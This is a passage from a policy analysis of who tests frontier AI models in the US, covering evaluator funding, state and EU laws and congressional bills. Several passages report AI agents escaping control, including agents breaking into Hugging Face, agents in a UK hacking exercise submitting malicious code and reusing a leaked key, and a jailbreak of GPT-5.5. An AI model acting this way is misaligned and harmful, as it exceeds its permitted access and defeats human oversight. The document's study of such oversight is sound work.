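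Think tanks also supply witnesses to Congress. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 about Chinese theft of American technology. She had spent seven years working on AI and national security and had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Few officials have that combination of experience. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University's policy centre testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, questioned him about the need for a strong federal testing apparatus. The Office of Technology Assessment could seldom have produced new work that quickly.

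Senators choose their witnesses, often people whose views they already know. A committee chair could order a study from the Office and expect it to cover options the chair disliked. A think tank has no duty to accept such a request, and it can drop a subject when a grant ends, even if Congress is about to vote on it.

Think tanks also have no access to unreleased models. Ramzanali could explain why the government should test models, but not what a test of OpenAI's next model would find. The evaluators can fill some of this gap. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September, and Apollo's chief executive has testified there too. The evaluators' confidentiality agreements presumably limit what they can tell a committee, so a senator who wanted the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report would probably have to demand it from Anthropic.

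Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, falls between an evaluator and a think tank. It collects data on trends in AI, tracks the construction of data centres and tests AI models on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Policymakers use this work, but Epoch relies mostly on released models and public records, and it does not investigate what happens inside a developer.

### Who pays

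METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and RAND, a large policy research institute, with about $17 million of it for METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). A year later, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work, according to its progress report (METR, 2025). By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about seven times the US centre's annual appropriation and a little less than UK AISI's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years.

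METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, and its donation page rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The page does not mention investors in those companies. METR does accept free use of the models, and it used about $400,000 worth in its six days at OpenAI. IFP estimates that a technical specialist at the US centre costs less than that per year. An evaluator that had to pay the normal price might have read far fewer records.

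Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's list of its larger gifts, *Funders*, shows five from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026.

| Date | Gift from Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | $70,000 |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 |
| July 2026 | $600,000 |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 |

These gifts total about $34.6 million, and the last makes up two-thirds of that. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, also gave $55 million to launch CSET in 2019. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. One couple's fortune has therefore paid for a large part of the measurement and policy advice on which Washington relies, though none of this shows that Moskovitz has influenced any finding. If the couple lost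 interest, several organisations could shrink at once, without a vote or a public explanation.

Funding from developers has also caused problems. OpenAI paid for the creation of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its questions did not know this until Epoch disclosed it in December 2024. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open. METR refuses fees, which looks like the more sensible policy.

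The largest sum involves a profit-making company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. That would average $200 million a year from each, or 20 times what Congress gives the US centre. These are expectations rather than signed budgets, and Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

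Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to withstand losing Anthropic as a partner, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it would gain if its customers believed the models were safe. If most of the new capacity ends up at Accenture, METR's better safeguards against conflicts of interest will cover only a small part of the testing.

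### Better than a weak public body?

In April 2026 Transformer was already writing about the "broken state of government evals". Since then METR, a private evaluator, has published findings about the faults of named American developers, which the US centre has stopped doing. It has also studied how companies use AI internally, which the centre's published work barely covers. The White House cannot dismiss METR's president after four days, and METR can employ people who used to work at a company that the US president dislikes.

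METR also recruits people the government has trouble hiring, probably in part because of its salaries and the freedom to publish. For researchers who want to study how AI agents misbehave and publish their findings, METR currently offers better jobs than the Commerce Department.

Private evaluators are weaker where the work needs state secrets or strong security. METR has to guard the secrets of several competing developers, and hackers have targeted it. In a note on its security, METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March and ran up a large bill, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information and called both incidents near-misses.

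| Test | Non-profit evaluators | Think tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Very good at developers that invite them, and limited elsewhere | Public documents and released products |
| Independence | METR takes no fees but needs companies' goodwill | Developers cannot exclude them, but donors matter |
| Competence | Strong, though few people have the skills | Strong on budgets and law, weaker on testing |
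| Openness | Conclusions are public, but much of the evidence may not be | Good |
| Permanence | Donations and agreements that companies can end | Donations |
| Power to make findings count | Publicity | Persuasion |

### Access by permission

The main objection to relying on non-profit evaluators is that they work by invitation, which a developer can withdraw. Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Banks cannot legally lock these supervisors out. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

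Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many of these relationships would disqualify a financial auditor. The criticism is fair, but it would apply to almost any competent body, because few people can test frontier models and most of them know each other. A public institute could at least impose legal rules on conflicts of interest.

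METR's experience shows how needing companies' permission affects an evaluator's work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But until a company agreed to the release of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

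METR disclosed that it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and did not consider very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Customers choosing between models, and officials deciding which developer to worry about, would want those comparisons. A public body with a legal right of access could publish them without fear of being excluded the following year.

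The private arrangements also cover only companies that agree to take part. xAI was not one of the four companies in METR's spring assessment, and METR had no way to make it participate.

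## US states and other governments

A government can compel a company to take part in an assessment, which METR could not do with xAI. Three American states now have laws that require large frontier developers to report on their models, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to hand over a model. The UK has no such law, but UK AISI has staff who can test a model's capabilities themselves. A government that wanted to replace the US centre's work would need both legal power and testers.

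### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws are aimed mainly at companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm has to come about in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but the state's amended text sets it at 50, like the other two laws.

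New York and California require developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The required frameworks and reports are identical in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither state sets a level of safety that developers must meet. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

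| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
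| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, and the White House Accord has no comparable provision. But a company can still limit its exposure to such lawsuits by promising less in its framework, as it can with an auditor it pays.

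The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, a critical safety incident generally requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California and Illinois use much the same definition. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and did not cause catastrophic damage, so OpenAI had to report it to California only if the exception applied, which lawyers could dispute. California keeps these reports secret, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one unless the company announces it.

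SB 53 also has a gap before any harm occurs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company does not have to tell the emergency office about a specific and substantial danger it has discovered, and that outside evaluators who report a danger get no protection from retaliation.

The laws require large developers to send each state a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public does not get these summaries, and until now outsiders have mostly learned about those risks from evaluators that the companies invited in.

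### Who reads the reports

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires. Companies and members of the public submit them through a portal on the web page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says the law suddenly made the office an important governing body for frontier AI.

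New York put its new office, called DIGIT, in the department that regulates banks and insurers. The department has broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, state Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

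Lawyers and emergency planners can check that a document arrived on time, covers what the law lists and agrees with the company's earlier statements, but not whether a model's safeguards work. In spring 2026 UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, and The Decoder reported that it took six hours to develop. A state official could not have discovered this by reading a company's own summary. None of the three laws requires a developer to let the state test a model.

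New York could hire people who know how to test AI models. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to share the costs of running the state's office, so its income should be steadier than the US centre's. The fees pay for administering the Act, and that work does not include testing. But a few technical staff could still make the office much better at spotting a weak risk assessment and asking the company about it.

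The states will publish little of what they receive. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. All three will produce yearly summaries without company names, but the laws cover so few large developers that the states may have to omit most of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

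Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that officials share safety reports with each other through a platform that financial regulators already have. If the states pooled their reports, one good technical team could read them for everyone, but a leak would expose more secrets.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois goes further than the others by requiring outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor each year from 2028. The act fixes some of the weaknesses of the White House Accord. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor has a right to see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's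 report within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who does not have to test any model. The state is entitled only to the redacted report, so the auditor could see evidence of a serious fault that no official reads. The Act also leaves "financial interest" undefined, so it is unclear, for example, whether Accenture's plan to invest alongside Anthropic in independent evaluation would stop it from auditing Anthropic.

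John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that an early draft of the bill would have let his next-door neighbour act as auditor. CNHI reported that amendments then set out who could qualify, but that TechNet, an industry group, still objected to audits without national standards. Both objections had merit, since auditors will have to judge compliance with frameworks that the companies wrote. The amendments drew on recommendations and requests from several groups, including Anthropic, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028.

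### UK AISI and American models

UK AISI has the testers that the states lack. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents from the summer credited UK AISI, but not the US centre, with finding faults. However, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has a section on the US centre's hacking tests next to one on UK AISI's. The centre was therefore getting public credit for testing an American model shortly before the administration told it to pause its reports.

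A section on a test does not prove that the test found a weakness, so Transformer may still be right about which institute finds more. The pause might also explain why the later documents credit the centre with no findings, or the centre may have found nothing that others had missed. Transformer suggests that UK AISI's closer links with the rest of its government also contribute to the UK's success. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director.

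These links help to explain why American developers cooperate with UK AISI. People who know how real attackers work test the models for free and can find faults before criminals do. Cooperation also carries little risk for developers, because UK AISI cannot block a release. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 system card that the models were a meaningful step up in hacking ability but still could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. Customers have more reason to believe a claim like that when a government institute has also tested the models.

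A developer could stop cooperating if the tests delayed a release or embarrassed it in front of customers. Even a developer that cooperates may not wait for the testers to finish. After UK AISI found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final safeguards worked.

The US government could also end the arrangement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department limited two Anthropic models to US citizens for almost three weeks. British testers presumably lost access unless the department made an exception. A longer order of the same kind could cut UK AISI off from the American models it most needs to see, regardless of what the developers wanted.

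In July, UK AISI gave AI agents open internet access during a simulated hacking exercise, and some of them acted against real systems outside the simulation. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside service providers. The institute had not told the agents how they could use the internet, which it named as a possible cause. It published an account in October and said that no harm had resulted. Public testers, like companies, can evidently lose control of a test, so any government that takes over testing also needs to secure its test environments.

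### The European Commission's powers

The Commission has had a stronger legal position than any of these bodies since 2 August 2026, when its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models took effect. It normally starts by asking a company for documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and require the company to fix a fault or withdraw the model from the EU market. A company that refuses access or otherwise breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

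For a developer with sales of $20 billion a year, 3% is $600 million. New York's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than half an hour of the same developer's sales.

The Commission's AI Office began asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents in October, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of how the rules would work in practice. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was "currently assessing the replies received" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

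The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Most of the attackers at Hugging Face were copies of a model that had never been on sale. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this view, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Act also applies to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials rather than an accidental escape.

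If the companies win this argument, the Commission will have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker powers over unreleased ones. The US centre's agreements and METR's inspections both cover some unreleased models. If the Commission wins, it could examine conduct that no American agency has clear power to investigate on safety grounds.

The Commission also needs people who can use these powers. Officials with legal training can assess much of the information it requested in October, but evaluating a frontier model takes specialists. METR already gives the AI Office technical help. The power to appoint outside experts makes this easier, but the Commission would be drawing on a small group who also work for the developers, UK AISI and the American non-profits.

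| Test | US states | UK AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents only | Early access, if the developer agrees | Legal right to demand a model on the EU market |
| Independence | Good, since developers cannot withhold their fees | No fees from developers, but needs their goodwill | Good, though open to trade pressure |
| Competence | Mostly legal | Strong | Partly dependent on outside experts |
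| Openness | Yearly summaries without names | Publishes findings on named models | Unproven until a case ends |
| Permanence | State law, unless Congress or a court overrides it | A government decision | EU law |
| Power to make findings count | Fines for breaking reporting rules or a company's own framework | None over releases | Large fines and limits on sales |

### Pre-emption and national interest

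The state laws could lose their force before the first audit in Illinois. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress has been reluctant. Transformer reports that a draft federal AI bill nearly failed because most Democrats thought its pre-emption clause was too broad.

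The California, New York and Illinois laws conflict very little, since New York rewrote its Act to match California's and Illinois copied most of the result. A White House official argued in an email to Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation", which is a fair worry in general but applies little to these three laws. Each state can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own, though Illinois will accept one only if federal rules also require independent audits.

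Foreign governments may not study what Americans need to know. UK AISI dropped bias from its remit in 2025, so it is unlikely to test whether a model treats Black and white American patients differently. The European Commission asked whether the July break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. American officials could also make cooperation harder, because the US centre has a duty to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies.

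Americans can read UK AISI's published findings for free, which partly replaces the reports that the US centre no longer publishes. Advice to the US government is harder to get from abroad. When federal officials were deciding in June whether to restrict Anthropic's models, they needed someone who could see the secret evidence, explain it that week and tell them when a company's claim was weak. British testers might have had the skill, but using them would have meant asking a foreign government to help decide which American products foreigners could use.

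## Proposals for protecting public capacity

Several members of Congress want to put the US centre into law, so that a commerce secretary could no longer rename or close it with an announcement. Their argument depends on three claims: that some of the centre's work needs a public body, that successors come late or do only part of the job, and that legal and financial safeguards work. The cases since 1995 support the first two claims fairly well, but give much less support to the third. The Office of Technology Assessment had a statute, a bipartisan board and a director with a six-year term, and Congress still closed it within a year of an election.

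### How much of the work needs a public body

Private groups can do more of the centre's work than its supporters tend to suggest. METR publishes findings about named American developers, which the centre no longer does, and IFP worked out the centre's costs from public documents. But a private group cannot make a company hand over a model, and it can rarely test one against secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work. It also has no standing to advise officials who must decide within days whether to restrict a product.

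A government could hire contractors with security clearances for the secret work, but it would still need its own staff to judge what they produce. When the Home Office closed its forensic laboratories, it kept no way to tell whether the replacement was cheaper.

Having a public body is not enough either. IFP describes how the White House hastily assembled a task force after Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that were much better at hacking in spring 2026. Weeks later, CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, still had no access to Anthropic's model. The centre was open throughout and had the expertise, but it lacked the money and standing to prepare other agencies, so a law that merely kept it open would have made little difference.

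### How late successors come

GAO published its first technology assessment seven years after the Office closed. England will have waited 22 years for a new national forensic service, and the government took nearly ten years to decide that it again needed a single body for local audit. A trained team already existed in the two faster cases. The Danish foundation opened within months of the decision to abolish the Danish Board of Technology, and METR was inside OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

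These cases probably overstate the problem, because closures that go smoothly attract few parliamentary inquiries. A delay in replacing a body also matters only if it causes harm. It clearly did in forensic science, but nobody has shown that Congress made worse decisions without the Office.

### The case against protection

Opponents of protection can reasonably say that the centre duplicates other bodies' work. The NSA now tests models for hacking ability, and UK AISI tests many of the same models. IFP, which wants a bigger centre, acknowledges that much of the centre's remit overlaps with the AI work of another NIST laboratory. Some of that overlap is waste, but a second tester can catch the first one's mistakes.

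A statute can also make a body slow to change. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists 17 functions for the centre, including researching how to label synthetic content and listing high-priority occupations for training. None mentions models that act outside their developers' control. Senator Todd Young introduced the bill in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The centre could probably have fitted work on such models under a general clause on testing, but a budget official looking for savings could have argued otherwise.

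Protecting an assessor from ministers also shields it from voters. If its staff share a political outlook, as the Heritage Foundation alleged of some of the Office's staff, an elected government may have good reason to replace them. The law also should not preserve a body that works badly. The Forensic Science Service was losing millions of pounds a year and had made serious mistakes, so guaranteeing its survival in that form would have been expensive and possibly unjust to defendants. These are good reasons to protect functions such as testing and publishing, while letting a government reorganise the bodies that perform them.

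A harder objection is that officials have to keep methods of attack secret, and a strict duty of openness might stop the security agencies from sharing what they know. But this doesn't justify hiding the criteria for judging a model's risk. In August five Democratic senators complained to the administration that its standards for judging risks to national security were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A developer could try to train a model to stay just under a published threshold, but would gain little if the test questions stayed secret.

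### What the bills would do

Congress funds agencies in two steps. One law authorises spending up to a set amount, and a separate yearly law appropriates the money. The sums in the bills below are authorisations, so the centre would receive none of that money unless Congress also appropriated it.

| Bill | Who would do the work | Access to models | Money or penalty | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
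| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | The centre, under a new name | By agreement, as now | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | House committee approved it, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | The centre, outside NIST, with licensed auditors | Audits by licensed organisations | $100 million for the centre; fines of $1 million per violation | Draft published, June 2026 |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952) | The centre, inside NIST | Voluntary | No sum in the section on the centre | Introduced, February 2026 |
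| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | The NSA, and a new board at NIST | At least 21 days before release | Fines of at least $100,000 a day | Introduced, July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | A new board in the Commerce Department | At least 45 days before release | Enforceable standards | Blocked on the Senate floor, September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | The Energy Department | Mandatory testing | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Sent to committee, September 2025 |

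The AI Security and Innovation Act advanced most easily. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called its $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer gives a more practical reason, which is that House rules stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, $20 million in the centre's case.

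The bill's $20 million a year is less than the $27 million that the president requested for 2027 and the $26 million that IFP estimates for a "limited" centre, able to run basic tests but with little capacity to work with industry or foreign governments. Over six years the bill would authorise $120 million, less than the British government's latest funding increase for UK AISI. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, told Transformer that with $20 million a year the centre could do roughly its current work, a little better.

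The Great American AI Act is much more ambitious. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft on 4 June with four other House members (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The centre would license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers and look for critical safety incidents. Developers would have to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and tell the centre about any hazard the auditors found (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

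Licensing would fill a gap in the White House Accord, which does not define who may call themselves an auditor. An organisation that overlooked obvious faults could presumably lose its licence, and therefore its business. But developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations, and the centre would need enough skilled staff to tell careful auditors from careless ones. Industry critics criticised the auditing rules as aggressive, but according to Transformer, a different clause, which would override state AI laws for three years, all but ended the draft's chances this Congress.

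In July its sponsors tried again with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says in a statement in Capitol Releases that it covers only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it cuts the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It would also create a public register of large frontier developers, and GAO would report each year on whether auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

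### The secrecy clause in the Senate bill

The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would give the centre a secure legal basis but might make its silence about American models permanent. Young introduced the bill with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and the tracker Congress.wiki showed no progress by May. The bill would order NIST to set up the centre within 90 days and to assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". It rules out any new enforcement power.

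Under the disclosure rules, a company that gave the centre material would decide for itself what counted as confidential. Only the company and the centre could see the confidential material, and the public could not obtain it through a freedom of information request. NIST's director could release information only in aggregated form, without identifying its source.

The centre could still publish reports on Chinese models that anyone can download. But if a developer marked an unreleased model's behaviour as confidential, the centre could hardly publish a report naming that model, as it did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Read literally, the rule would also stop it from sharing such material with the NSA or UK AISI. The drafters probably wanted to reassure companies that volunteer their models, but the bill would give those companies more control over the centre's findings than Anthropic has over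 METR's.

### The bill that one senator blocked

On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a vote unless a senator objects. Texas Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

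The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) summarises the debate, in which Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves rather than maximise their value.

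Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with conflicting state laws, and said Congress should not legislate hastily. His concern about haste was reasonable, since the bill did not yet have a number and Warner was asking the Senate to pass it without a committee hearing. His worry about the department is also hard to dismiss, because Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without a published standard.

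Cruz chairs the committee that handles such bills, and said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Two weeks earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. The senators may disagree less about whether to act than about who decides and what happens to state laws. On the morning of Warner's request, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election.

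Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### A statute and a steady budget

A statute protects a body against abolition by executive decision, but not against Congress, which defunded the Office in 1995. In England, a statute also did not stop the government from ending the Audit Commission's inspections several years before Parliament passed the Act that closed it. A statute is more useful for reviving a body later, as Congress did with the Administrative Conference in 2009.

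The US centre has been through most kinds of disruption short of abolition. A statute like the one in the House bill would have made it harder to rename, but would not by itself have stopped the White House from removing its director, Collin Burns, after four days, or kept its reports coming. Transformer argues, reasonably, that legal permanence would help the centre recruit, because few people leave a well-paid job for an office that might disappear.

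Steady funding would have helped the Office more than its statute did. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes the 2026 spending agreement, in which Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million to the centre. The broader programme therefore has a minimum, while the centre has only a maximum. Reversing those two phrases would be a simple safeguard for the centre.

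Congress can also appropriate money years in advance, but it can later cancel it. It funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025 it cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation wound down. UK AISI's funding settlement covers several years but rests on a government decision, so a new government could cut it too. New York's plan to charge large developers for its AI office is more secure, because an official who wanted to cut the office's funding would also have to give up the fees.

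IFP suggests two other sources of funding. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. The foundation might pay for fellowships, but the centre should not depend on gifts from companies whose models it tests. NIST also has an account of about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can choose how to spend roughly 70% of it. Doubling the centre's $10 million would take a little over 1% of that discretionary money.

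### Whether to leave NIST

A host agency can give a small body a great deal of help or only the minimum. Being part of a larger agency also makes the body a less obvious target for cuts, as it did for GAO's technology assessment team until the House tried to cut GAO itself. But it made the vacancy at the head of the centre easy to ignore, because NIST's director could run the centre as well.

Transformer reports that the Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and that the House bill would order a study of such a move. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State instead. They mainly argue that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding fault in American products. Energy has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while War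 and State know more about military use and diplomacy.

Each alternative has a similar conflict. The War Department buys AI for its own use and has quarrelled with Anthropic, and the State Department has trade partners to please. The Energy Department looks the strongest of the three for testing, since its laboratories already do classified weapons work. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, chose that department for his bill, which Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes. But a move would take time, and the centre would probably lose some staff. Unless Congress gives the centre power to license auditors or companies, it seems better to leave it at NIST, whose standards other organisations already use, and focus on its budget.

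### Access and publication

Voluntary access has worked better than sceptics might have expected. Five developers signed agreements with the centre, and many gave it models without safeguards. Voluntary access is weak when a company stays out, as xAI did with METR's spring assessment, or wants to punish a tester for a bad result.

Warner's July bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would make government access to AI models mandatory instead of leaving it to developers' permission. According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and details of how it runs. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* notes that the government could not block the release or order the company to fix a fault. The minimum fine of $100,000 a day would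 total $36.5 million over a year, less than 0.2% of annual sales of $20 billion, so a determined developer of that size could afford to refuse.

Collecting the weights of every frontier model would also create a very attractive target for thieves. The law could instead let government testers work on the developer's own computers, with the model's safeguards switched off. The European Commission has had a legal right of access since August, but its first dispute may be about whether that right covers models not yet on the market. A useful American law would have to cover those models explicitly, because most of the Hugging Face attackers were copies of an unreleased model.

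No one had a legal duty to publish in any of the American cases. The 1972 Act allowed the Office's board to release reports but did not require it to, which worked because members of Congress wanted to use them. The centre had no such protection when officials reportedly told it to stop in June 2026. A statutory duty to publish would have forced the officials either to allow the reports to be published or to break the law openly.

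A workable duty to publish would need limits. The centre could publish scores and a plain account of any serious fault soon after a model's release, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. For what it leaves out, it could follow METR's good example of disclosing when a company has removed material and whether that material mattered. However, developers that can refuse to hand over their models might do so to avoid bad publicity, so Congress should probably not pass the duty without the right of access.

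### Protecting the director

A rule allowing the president to dismiss the director only for misconduct or neglect would have protected Burns. But it could also force the next president to keep a director whom the previous one had chosen for loyalty.

The Supreme Court may not allow every form of such a rule. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it struck down a similar protection for the single head of the federal consumer finance agency, but it has accepted protection for some lower-ranking officials with narrow duties. A model-testing centre inside NIST is therefore a better candidate for this protection than an independent agency with power over releases. This is another reason to be cautious about the more ambitious plans for moving the centre.

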